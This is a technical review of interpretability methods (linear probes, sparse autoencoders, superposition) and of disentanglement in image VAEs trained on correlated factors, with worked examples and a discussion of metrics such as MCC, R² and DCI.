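# Sparse Autoencoders, Linear Probes and the Goal of Disentangled Representations

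## Features, probes, sparse autoencoders and what disentanglement means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it consists of breaking a network's internal numbers down into "features", each of which is supposed to stand for a single concept, such as the past tense, a positive tone or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers mostly use two tools for this. A linear probe learns to recognise a concept from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns recurring components without labels. Features are disentangled if each one tracks and controls only one concept. Disentanglement matters for detecting or suppressing one behaviour of a language model without disturbing the rest. However, researchers mostly judge features one concept at a time, as if concepts were independent. Both "feature" and "independent"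 also have several meanings.

### Activations and the word "feature"

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, from a few hundred dimensions in small models to many thousands in large ones. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

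So researchers look for other units, which they call features. They use the word in at least three senses. A feature can be a property of the input, such as being in the past tense. It can be a direction in activation space along which the network encodes that property. Or it can be one coordinate in the output of a featurizer, which is any map from activations to a new list of numbers that should be easier to interpret. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate terms for the pattern in the input (feature), the direction that encodes it (feature vector) and the number that measures how strongly it is present (feature activation).

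Definitions of a feature vary across the literature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans can understand. They settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to representing, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires a feature both to predict a concept and to influence the model's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), counts any subspace as a feature and leaves experiments to determine whether it is meaningful.

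Using the word "feature" loosely does some harm, because every coordinate of an SAE is a feature by construction, even if it matches no property of the input. "Concept" is the safer word for a property that an experimenter can label or generate. A feature is then one coordinate of a featurizer's output, together with its direction, and experimenters must test whether it matches a concept. When experimenters build directions into synthetic activations, those directions are the true features.

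### Directions and superposition

Both probes and SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. Write φᵢ for the direction of concept i and αᵢ for how strongly the concept is present. The activation h is then approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Adding more of φᵢ to h should strengthen concept i in whatever the model does next. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, and counterexamples have refuted it. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that nothing could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a failing concept is not one of those it covers.

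Lee and colleagues would rather have researchers make claims about one concept, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Their cases support this. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones. They also separate two claims that are easily confused: that a linear classifier can recover a concept from the activation, and that the later layers use it. A successful probe supports only the first.

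Superposition is the further hypothesis that a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to pass five concepts through two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a concept at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. A threshold can remove this interference when few concepts are present at once, but the interference adds up when many are present.

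It is still an open question whether large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons. Methods designed for superposition can also produce interpretable features when there is no superposition.

### Linear probes and differences of means

A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on activations to detect a concept. It computes a score, w·h + b, from the activation vector h and converts it into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The vector w is the probe's direction, and the score is its feature.

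The difference-in-means vector requires no training. It is the mean activation over examples with the concept minus the mean over examples without it, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the examples come in pairs that differ only in the concept, the subtraction cancels whatever the two examples in each pair share.

The two methods can find very different directions from the same labels. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared cases in which a model obeyed its system prompt, the standing instructions from a developer, with cases in which it obeyed the user. The absolute cosine similarity between the two methods' directions averaged 0.069 across layers, where 1 means the directions lie on the same line and 0 means they are at right angles.

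*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how logistic regression can find a direction that differs from the feature's own. To illustrate the argument, suppose the truth of a statement has the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated concept has the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). With strengths t and u, the activation is t(1, 0) + u(0.6, 0.8). If t and u vary independently, u has the same average among true and false statements, so the difference in means lies along (1, 0), truth's own direction. But projecting an activation onto that direction gives t + 0.6u, which also depends on the unrelated concept. Logistic regression removes this dependence by tilting towards (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the unrelated concept's direction, so the projection becomes 0.8t.

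This makes (0.8, −0.6) better for detecting truth but worse for controlling it. Adding (0.8, −0.6) to an activation raises t by 1.25 and lowers u by 0.75, whereas adding (1, 0) changes only t. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means directions classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's outputs. The advantage of difference in means depends on truth and the other concept varying independently. If they tend to occur together, the class averages also differ in u, and the difference in means tilts towards (0.6, 0.8).

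### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into features f, and its decoder turns the features back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are many more features than dimensions. Training minimises a loss with two parts, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the size of the features:

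loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. L0 is the average number that remain active. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a small model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. The columns of D normally have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the features and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making anything sparser.

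The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate feature strengths. For a lone feature of true strength a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. Top-K SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest values of Wx + b and set the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly.

A small example illustrates both variants. The activation is x = (2, 0, 1), and the SAE has four features, named after concepts for convenience. Each row of W is the corresponding feature's direction, c is zero, and b is −1 for the passive-voice feature and zero for the others.

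| Feature | Direction | Wx + b | ReLU | Top-K, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive sentiment | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Science | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passive voice | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The input x contains past tense at strength 2 and science at strength 1. It contains no passive voice, but the passive-voice direction overlaps with the past-tense one, so the passive-voice feature activates at 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2. The ReLU version reconstructs x as (2.12, 0.16, 1). Its squared error is 0.04 and its penalty, with λ = 0.1, is 0.32, for a total loss of 0.36. The Top-K version sets the passive-voice activation to zero and reconstructs x exactly.

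Now let the input contain passive voice at strength 2 and nothing else, so that x = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The values of Wx + b are 1.2, 1.6, 0 and 1. Top-K keeps the two largest, past tense and positive sentiment, and again rebuilds x exactly. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, even though the passive-voice feature, the only one present in the input, has been set to zero. A trained encoder should do better than these hand-picked weights, but only up to a limit. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that one linear step followed by ReLU is too simple to recover sparse features optimally, even where recovery is possible in principle.

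### Steering through a feature

Steering a model means changing a feature's value inside the running network and observing what the model then does. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, use a procedure that works for any featurizer with a decoder. They encode the activation, set the chosen feature to α times its highest value in the training data, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error, so that any change in behaviour comes from the edit and not from the SAE's inaccuracy. For an SAE, the edited activation simplifies to x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ, where x is the original activation, fᵢ is the feature's original value, v is its new value and dᵢ is its direction. Steering with a probe direction or a difference in means also adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, but doesn't need an encoder.

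In the table's example, suppose the positive-sentiment feature never exceeded 0.6 in training and α is 5. Steering sets the feature to 3, which moves the activation from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 3, 1). When the SAE encodes the new activation, the passive-voice feature rises from 0.2 to 2.6, because its direction also overlaps with the positive-sentiment direction. Whether the model's text becomes more passive depends on what the later layers compute from the new activation. The SAE alone can't show this, because its training never involved the model's output.

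### Disentanglement and identifiability

A representation is disentangled when each concept has its own feature and each feature represents only one concept. Either condition can fail while the other holds. In feature splitting, for example, ten features may each track a part of the past tense and nothing else, which violates the first condition. The second fails when a single feature's activation rises with both the past tense and positive sentiment. Standard scores such as MCC and DCI test these conditions by correlating features with concepts or predicting concepts from features, but testing whether changing a feature changes the model's output requires a steering experiment.

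A representation is identifiable if the features a method finds are the only ones that the data and the method's assumptions allow, up to a stated class of harmless changes. Mueller and colleagues set out formal grades of identifiability. Under strong identifiability, any two solutions f and f′ satisfy f = SPf′ + c, where P reorders the features, S rescales each of them and c shifts them. Weak identifiability requires only f = Af′ + c, where A may mix the features and, in the simplest case, can be any invertible matrix.

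A featurizer that outputs (3s, −t) for two concepts, tense t and sentiment s, has recovered them up to order and scale. Relabeling the coordinates gives one usable feature per concept. A featurizer that outputs (t + s, t − s) has recovered them only up to a linear mix. This mix loses no information, since half the sum of the coordinates is t and half their difference is s, and a linear classifier trained on both coordinates does as well as it would on t and s. But neither coordinate alone tracks tense, and raising the first by 1 while holding the second fixed raises t and s by one half each. Researchers label, monitor and steer single features, so the features are usable only when the featurizer recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

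Reconstruction error cannot distinguish the two featurizers because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, any invertible transformation inserted after the encoder can be undone before the decoder, leaving the rebuilt activation identical. The sparsity penalty is meant to distinguish them. Consider two concepts with perpendicular directions, each either absent or present at strength 1, and compare their own directions with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, allowing coefficients of either sign. Leaving out the factor λ, an input with one concept has a penalty of 1 with the concepts' own directions and 1.41 with the rotated pair, while an input with both has penalties of 2 and 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the concepts' own directions if the concepts rarely occur together, but favours the rotated pair once inputs with both are more than about 0.7 times as common as inputs with exactly one.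 A ReLU SAE has no negative coefficients and would need a different calculation, but the example shows that a sparsity penalty can favour entangled features when concepts often occur together.

Klindt and colleagues are more hopeful, and see the two grades as successive steps. A theorem they cite shows that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects ends up with activations that are a linear transformation of the variables behind the data. Sparse coding then has to undo that transformation. With N possible concepts of which at most K are present at once, this is feasible if the number of dimensions exceeds some multiple of K log(N/K). For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, K log(N/K) is about 920, which even after multiplying by the constant factor could be a plausible number of dimensions for a language model. The argument is weakest where it combines the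 two steps, because the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, while superposition means having fewer dimensions than variables. The classical guarantees that sparse coding has a unique solution also require directions with little overlap, and Barez and colleagues think that strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

Not every task requires the strict grade of disentanglement, in which each feature is recovered individually. According to Joshi and colleagues, a linear mix of features is enough for a binary classifier, but editing a piece of knowledge requires individual features. Steering may need only a block of features that jointly represents one concept and no other, though this helps only if the whole block is steered, and common practice is to steer one feature. Joshi and colleagues also argue that no method can separate concepts that always change together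 in the data without further assumptions.

### Four things that "independence" can mean

Claims about disentanglement often lean on independence, and the word can stand for any of four assumptions:

- The concepts vary independently in the data. Knowing a sentence's tense does not help to guess its sentiment, and the concept correlation ρ is zero.
- The concepts' directions are orthogonal, that is, at right angles in activation space.
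- One feature suffices for one concept, both to detect it and to change it.
- Changing one concept leaves the others unchanged. This is selectivity, and it is what a person who steers a model wants.

An experimenter can secure independent variation by generating balanced sentences, but ordinary text does not provide it. Orthogonality is easy to measure but is weak evidence, because nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. In 4,000 dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity of two random directions averages about 0.013. Lee and colleagues report this objection to earlier claims about the geometry of concepts. Selectivity is sometimes part of the definition of a linear representation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) follows earlier theoretical work in counting a direction as the linear representation of a concept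 only if adding it leaves the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. Whether a direction found by a probe or an SAE meets that condition has to be tested.

The other three assumptions do not guarantee it, even jointly. Let an activation have two coordinates, t for tense (1 for past, −1 for present) and s for sentiment (1 for positive, −1 for negative). All four combinations are equally common in the experimenter's sentences, so the concepts vary independently. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. A featurizer outputs t and s exactly, so one feature suffices to detect each concept. Suppose that the later layers compute two output scores:

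past-tense score = 2t

positive-sentiment score = 2s + t

One feature is also enough to control sentiment, since flipping s always flips the sign of the sentiment score, whatever the tense. Yet raising t by 3 raises the past-tense score by 6 and also raises the positive-sentiment score by 3, even though nothing was wrong with the data, the directions or the features. The sentiment score could depend on t because past-tense passages happened to be more positive in the model's original training text. Balancing the sentences in a later experiment does not remove this dependence. The network does have a selective direction for tense, (1, −0.5), which raises the past-tense score without changing the sentiment score. This direction is not orthogonal to the sentiment direction.

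## Image models trained on correlated factors

Researchers first pursued the goal of one feature per concept in small image models, mostly in the late 2010s. They called concepts "factors of variation", or "factors", and the coordinates of a learned representation "latents". Each image was generated from known factor values, so researchers could compare every latent with the true factors. In the Shapes3D dataset, for instance, each image shows one object in a room, and the factors include the object's size, its colour and the viewing angle. The standard datasets contain every combination of factor values equally often, so the factors vary independently.

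### One latent per factor

The usual tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent. The VAE draws a random value from each of these normal distributions, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the values drawn. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over the latents z, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution that the latents should follow. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The prior is factorized, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)p(z₃)…, so the latents are independent under it.

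An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value to push the latents harder towards the prior. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on total correlation, which measures how strongly the latents depend on one another across the dataset. Researchers developed these methods hoping that independent latents would correspond to independent factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone cannot secure this. The idea of the proof is a rotation. Suppose a perfect VAE stores object size in z₁ and viewing angle in z₂, both independent standard normal variables. Now define

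u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Rotation doesn't change the distribution of two independent standard normal variables, so u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables too. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then draws the image as before will produce the same images with the same probabilities. Yet u₁ and u₂ each mix size with angle. Almost any other rotation would also mix them, so there are infinitely many such models. For a factorized prior that isn't normal, the proof stretches each latent separately to make it normal, rotates the latents, and then reverses the stretching. An unsupervised method uses only the images, so it cannot tell the disentangled model from the entangled ones.

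The theorem does not rule out that a particular architecture might favour the right solution on particular data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings chosen using one dataset and one score did at least as well as random settings only 54.9% of the time when tested on a different dataset with a different score.

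### Why correlated factors favour entanglement

The work described so far concerned independent factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when factors are correlated. Their example is foot length and body height. People can imagine either one changing without the other, but in any collection of photographs tall people mostly have long feet.

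A disentangled VAE would have one latent for height and another for foot length. Because the prior makes the latents independent, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data. It would therefore fit the data worse than a model that avoided this mistake. More precisely, Proposition 1 of the paper states that if the prior factorizes, the true factors are correlated, and a smooth invertible map can turn the factors into variables that follow the prior, then a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its latents are entangled.

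The proof shows that a model's average log-likelihood falls short of the optimum by the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the distribution the model implies for them. A disentangled model implies a factorized distribution, so the shortfall cannot be zero when the factors are correlated. For two normally distributed factors with correlation ρ, the smallest shortfall is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or about 0.51 nats per image at ρ = 0.8.

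An entangled model can avoid the shortfall altogether. Scale height h and foot length l to mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be 0.8. Then the latents

size = (h + l)/√3.6

proportion = (h − l)/√0.4

each have variance 1 and are independent, exactly as the prior requires. But raising the size latent makes the person taller and the feet longer. Another perfect solution keeps h as one latent and uses (l − 0.8h)/0.6, foot length relative to what height predicts, as the other. So a single latent can still be clean, but not both.

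This proposition is stronger than the earlier theorem. When the factors are independent, infinitely many entangled models have the same likelihood as the disentangled one, so training may still reach the disentangled model with a lucky random seed, whereas when the factors are correlated, the disentangled model has a lower likelihood than an entangled one. Still, VAEs maximise only a lower bound on the likelihood, and their architecture or extra penalties might favour disentanglement, so the proposition doesn't settle whether trained models are entangled.

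### How entangled the latents became

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. They used the same six methods as the earlier study and three image datasets: Shapes3D, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each training set they correlated one pair of factors and sampled the others uniformly. With the pair's values a and b rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sampling rule was

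p(a, b) ∝ exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²)

A small σ keeps a and b close together. σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond very roughly to ρ values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and an infinite σ means no correlation.

To measure entanglement, the researchers trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and recorded how much each prediction relied on each latent. They used these values as the strengths of links between factors and latents, then raised a threshold and removed the links that fell below it. A pair's score is the highest threshold at which shared latents still connect its two factors, so a higher score means more entanglement. The table gives the mean score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

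| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |
| Shapes3D: colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | – | – |
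| Shapes3D: colour and viewing angle | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | – | – |

Entanglement rises with correlation on all three datasets, but the effect is large only on Shapes3D. Penalising dependence among the latents more directly did not help. On the size and viewing-angle pair, entanglement rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at σ = 0.2 for β-VAE, from 0.05 to 0.41 for β-TCVAE, and from 0.03 to 0.48 for FactorVAE. Proposition 1 would lead us to expect this, because a stricter independence requirement rules out the disentangled solution more strongly.

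The entangled latents resembled the size and proportion latents above. In models trained on Shapes3D with object size and viewing angle strongly correlated, one latent typically moved both factors together along the line of correlation, and another moved them in opposite directions across it. The models still encoded the information needed to separate the two factors. One such model correctly reconstructed images with a large object and a small viewing angle, a combination absent from its training data, and the encodings of these images extended the regular grid formed by those of familiar images.

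Standard disentanglement scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend with correlation strength. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores on the correlated pair alone, only DCI clearly detected the entanglement.

### Why separate factors that go together?

If height and foot length are correlated in the data, a single size latent summarizes them efficiently. Träuble and colleagues nonetheless give three reasons for wanting separate latents. First, correlations change between datasets. A model trained on people of one sex and a narrow age range may later be used on people whose height and foot length are related differently. Second, users may want to change one factor alone or generate combinations missing from the data. Third, if a latent mixes a protected attribute with a relevant one, decisions based on the relevant attribute will also depend on the protected one. Their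 measure of unfairness rose with the correlation.

The second reason matters most for steering a language model. A user who only wants to predict more data of the same kind benefits less from separating the factors.

### Repairs with labels and pairs

The first repair uses a few labels after training. Träuble and colleagues located the two entangled latents, fitted a linear regression from them to the two true factors, and replaced the latents with the predictions. At σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images lowered the score for size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 lowered it only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the other pairs. The regression works when the two latents contain a roughly linear mix of the two factors and little else. It can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour. A small neural network with 1,000 labels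 lowered the colour and size score from 0.30 to 0.16, but the colour and viewing-angle score only from 0.25 to 0.20.

The other fix changes the training data. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) trained models on pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, like neighbouring frames of a video. They proved that if the factors are independent and the number that changed is known, such pairs make the factors identifiable, even if nobody records which ones changed. Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates the number instead. It encodes both images, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and gives each shared latent one averaged value for the pair. Only the remaining latents can then encode the difference between the images.

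This puts the size and proportion latents at a disadvantage. When two images differ only in foot length, both latents have to change, and averaging either one makes the reconstruction worse. A separate latent for foot length avoids this problem.

Träuble and colleagues tested the method on correlated data, using pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. They sampled the changed factor's new value conditional on the correlated factor, so both images still followed the correlation and the change was often tiny. The models were consistently much better disentangled, often perfectly so by the DCI metric, regardless of the correlation strength. This result is stronger than the one obtained with a few labels, but it requires pairs in which every other factor is identical. Such pairs are easy to generate with synthetic images but hard to find in a photo collection.

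Later methods have tried to avoid assuming that factors are independent. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, required only that every combination of two latents' values be possible, however rare. Height and foot size can then be correlated, as long as a few tall people have small feet. Their method improved DCI disentanglement by up to 61% over standard VAE methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also has no independence penalty. It reports a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D without correlation and about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs, a drop smaller than the spread between runs.

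### What carries over to language models

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) distinguishes a VAE, which shapes its representation during training, from an SAE, which decomposes the activations of an already trained network. An SAE also has no prior distribution to match. Its loss has no penalty for combinations of features that never occur, so Proposition 1 does not apply to it.

The impossibility theorem is also less of an obstacle for SAEs. For priors that aren't normal, the rotation argument needs a decoder flexible enough to undo the stretching, and an SAE's decoder is linear. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, as Klindt and colleagues argue, an intractable nonlinear problem becomes a well-studied linear one. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for solving the problem in two steps.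 The paper reports state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks from an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis, a classical method for undoing linear mixes of independent variables. However, Joshi and colleagues caution that even interpretable SAE features need not be unique.

The VAE's prior does not transfer easily to an SAE. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, put a standard normal prior into a Top-K SAE trained on a one-layer language model. With the variance fixed and no random sampling, the KL term reduces to half the squared length of the feature vector. Rotating the vector does not change its length, so this term alone cannot favour the right directions. With sampling on, the noise kept changing which features were in the top k, and the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.90 to 0.33 at best.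 Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.35.

A sparsity penalty does distinguish between rotations, and it tolerates some correlation between concepts. In the earlier example of two perpendicular directions, the penalty switched to the rotated pair when inputs with both concepts were about 0.7 times as common as inputs with exactly one. If each concept is present in 4% of inputs and both are present in 2%, this ratio is only 0.5, so the penalty still favours the separate directions, even though ρ is about 0.48. Above the threshold, it favours the same kind of mix as size and proportion. An SAE can therefore make the same mistake as the VAE, but for a different reason and only when the concepts occur together often enough.

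Sparse shift autoencoders also use pairs, learning from the differences between paired texts, but the limit that Joshi and colleagues set for concepts that always change together still applies. For ordinary SAEs, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) states a condition of the same form as one in the 2020 theorem on image pairs. For each feature, there must be some chance that two randomly drawn inputs share that active feature and no other. Correlated features can meet this condition unless they always occur together. The guarantee also requires that features active together have sufficiently distinct directions. It promises only that separate training runs will agree, not that their features will match the true concepts.

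## Do the standard scores measure disentanglement?

Researchers rely on standard scores to decide whether a method separates concepts, but most of these scores failed to detect the entanglement in Träuble and colleagues' image models. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on identifiable representations from major machine-learning venues between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. All three compare features with labelled concepts, but they measure different properties, and each can be misleading when concepts are correlated or when features far outnumber concepts.

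### MCC and R²

Suppose an experimenter has n inputs, with known values for d concepts z₁, …, z_d and computed values for m features f₁, …, f_m. To find the mean correlation coefficient, MCC, the experimenter correlates every concept with every feature, then pairs each concept with a different feature so that the average correlation is as high as possible:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, f_π(i))|

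Here π(i) is the feature paired with concept i. The score is 1 if every concept has its own feature that is a rescaled copy of it, possibly with the sign flipped. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) describes MCC as unaffected by transformations of single coordinates. With Pearson correlation, this is true only of linear transformations. If z follows a standard normal distribution, z and z³ have a Pearson correlation of only 0.77. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, gives 1.

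Benchmarks with synthetic activations, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), also report an "MCC", but theirs compares an SAE's directions with the true features and uses no concept labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), this version of MCC stayed above 0.55 at every L0 tested.

R² measures how well a regression can predict each concept from all the features together:

R²ⱼ = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting zⱼ) / (variance of zⱼ)

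The overall score is the average over concepts, preferably measured on inputs the regression was not trained on. Because a linear regression can undo a linear mix, R² tests only for the weak grade of identifiability, whereas MCC is meant for the strict one. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses MCC for single components and R² for whole subspaces.

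### DCI and its extensions

DCI also starts by training a probe to predict every concept from all the features. The experimenter then records how much the prediction of concept j relies on feature i. With a linear probe, this importance rᵢⱼ can be the absolute weight of the feature, rescaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1. The first two scores measure how concentrated these numbers are:

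Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_d pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ / Σₖ rᵢₖ

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ rᵢⱼ log_m rᵢⱼ

The disentanglement D of a feature is 1 if it helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally to predict all of them. The completeness C of a concept is 1 if a single feature predicts it and 0 if all features contribute equally. Overall D is the average over features, weighted by their importance, and overall C is the plain average over concepts. The informativeness I is 1 minus the probe's normalised prediction error.

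Sentiment (negative to positive) and formality (casual to formal), for example, are both graded concepts. A ReLU SAE has no negative feature values, so it might use one feature for how positive a text is and another for how negative, and likewise two for formality. A linear probe recovers sentiment by subtracting the negativity feature from the positivity feature, so it relies on both equally.

| Feature | Importance for sentiment | Importance for formality |
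|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 |
| Formal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Casual | 0 | 0.5 |

Each feature corresponds to one concept, so D is 1. Each concept is spread evenly over two of the four features, so C is 1 − log₄ 2 = 0.5. The base of this logarithm is the total number of features, so splitting a concept lowers completeness less in a larger SAE. With 16,384 features, a concept split evenly over two of them has a completeness of 0.93, and one split evenly over ten has 0.76.

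Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added two more scores. Size, S = d/m, is the number of concepts divided by the number of features. Explicitness, E, measures how powerful a probe has to be to extract a concept. The experimenter trains probes of increasing capacity κ and plots their loss ℓ against it:

Eⱼ = 1 − Aⱼ / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_baseline − ℓ_best)]

Aⱼ is the area between this curve and the lowest loss reached with these features. The denominator is the area we would get if the loss fell in a straight line from the loss of a baseline guess to the best possible loss. E is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other.

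Together these scores can show which grade of identifiability a featurizer has reached. If there are as many features as concepts and a linear probe gives D = C = I = 1, the features match the concepts up to order, sign and scale. If E is measured starting from a linear probe, I = E = 1 guarantees only that the features are a linear mix of the concepts. Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true concepts evenly, which in theory gives D = C = 0 and I = E = 1. With neural-network probes on images of a robot arm, they measured D = 0.13, C = 0.22 and I = E = 1.

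Their results also show that D depends strongly on the probe. The raw pixels of the robot-arm images had a D of 0.22 with neural-network probes but 0.84 with random forests, which combine many decision trees. A β-VAE had a D of only 0.39 with random forests. Pixels are not disentangled features of a robot arm's movements, so a D value means little unless we know which probe and importance measure were used.

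The scores can disagree even when there are only two concepts. In the following table, z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the importances come from an exact linear probe.

| Features | MCC | R² | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3z₂, −z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive and negative parts of z₁ and z₂ | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z₁ + 0.5z₂, 0.5z₁ + z₂ | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

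MCC is higher for the mixed features in the third row than for the split features in the second, although only the split features keep the two concepts apart. D, in contrast, penalizes the mixed features too much. It is almost as low in the third row as in the fourth, although each feature in the third row mainly follows one concept. This happens because the probe has to cancel the unwanted concept, so z₁ equals 4/3 of the first feature minus 2/3 of the second. The second feature therefore gets a third of the importance, and the entropy of a split of two thirds to one third is already close to that of an even split.

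### Testing the scores with constructed features

A trained featurizer can do badly for many reasons, so a surprising score might reflect a problem with the featurizer or with the score itself. Joshi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by sampling the concepts and computing the features from them with a fixed formula, instead of training a featurizer. They typically used five concepts and 1,000 samples. They therefore knew whether the features were disentangled, and could vary the data while keeping the formula the same. A high score is a false positive if the features do not recover the concepts to the required grade, and a low score is a false negative if they do.

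The paper's running example is a current flowing through a resistor. Four quantities describe the circuit: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. An engineer can measure each one separately but can't vary all four independently, because R depends on T, and V = IR. This leaves only two degrees of freedom. Features for T and I alone therefore contain all the information about the circuit, but someone who labels all four quantities might conclude that the featurizer had missed half of them. The example also covers ordinary correlation. If a thermostat links temperature to current imperfectly, the two are correlated but neither determines the other.

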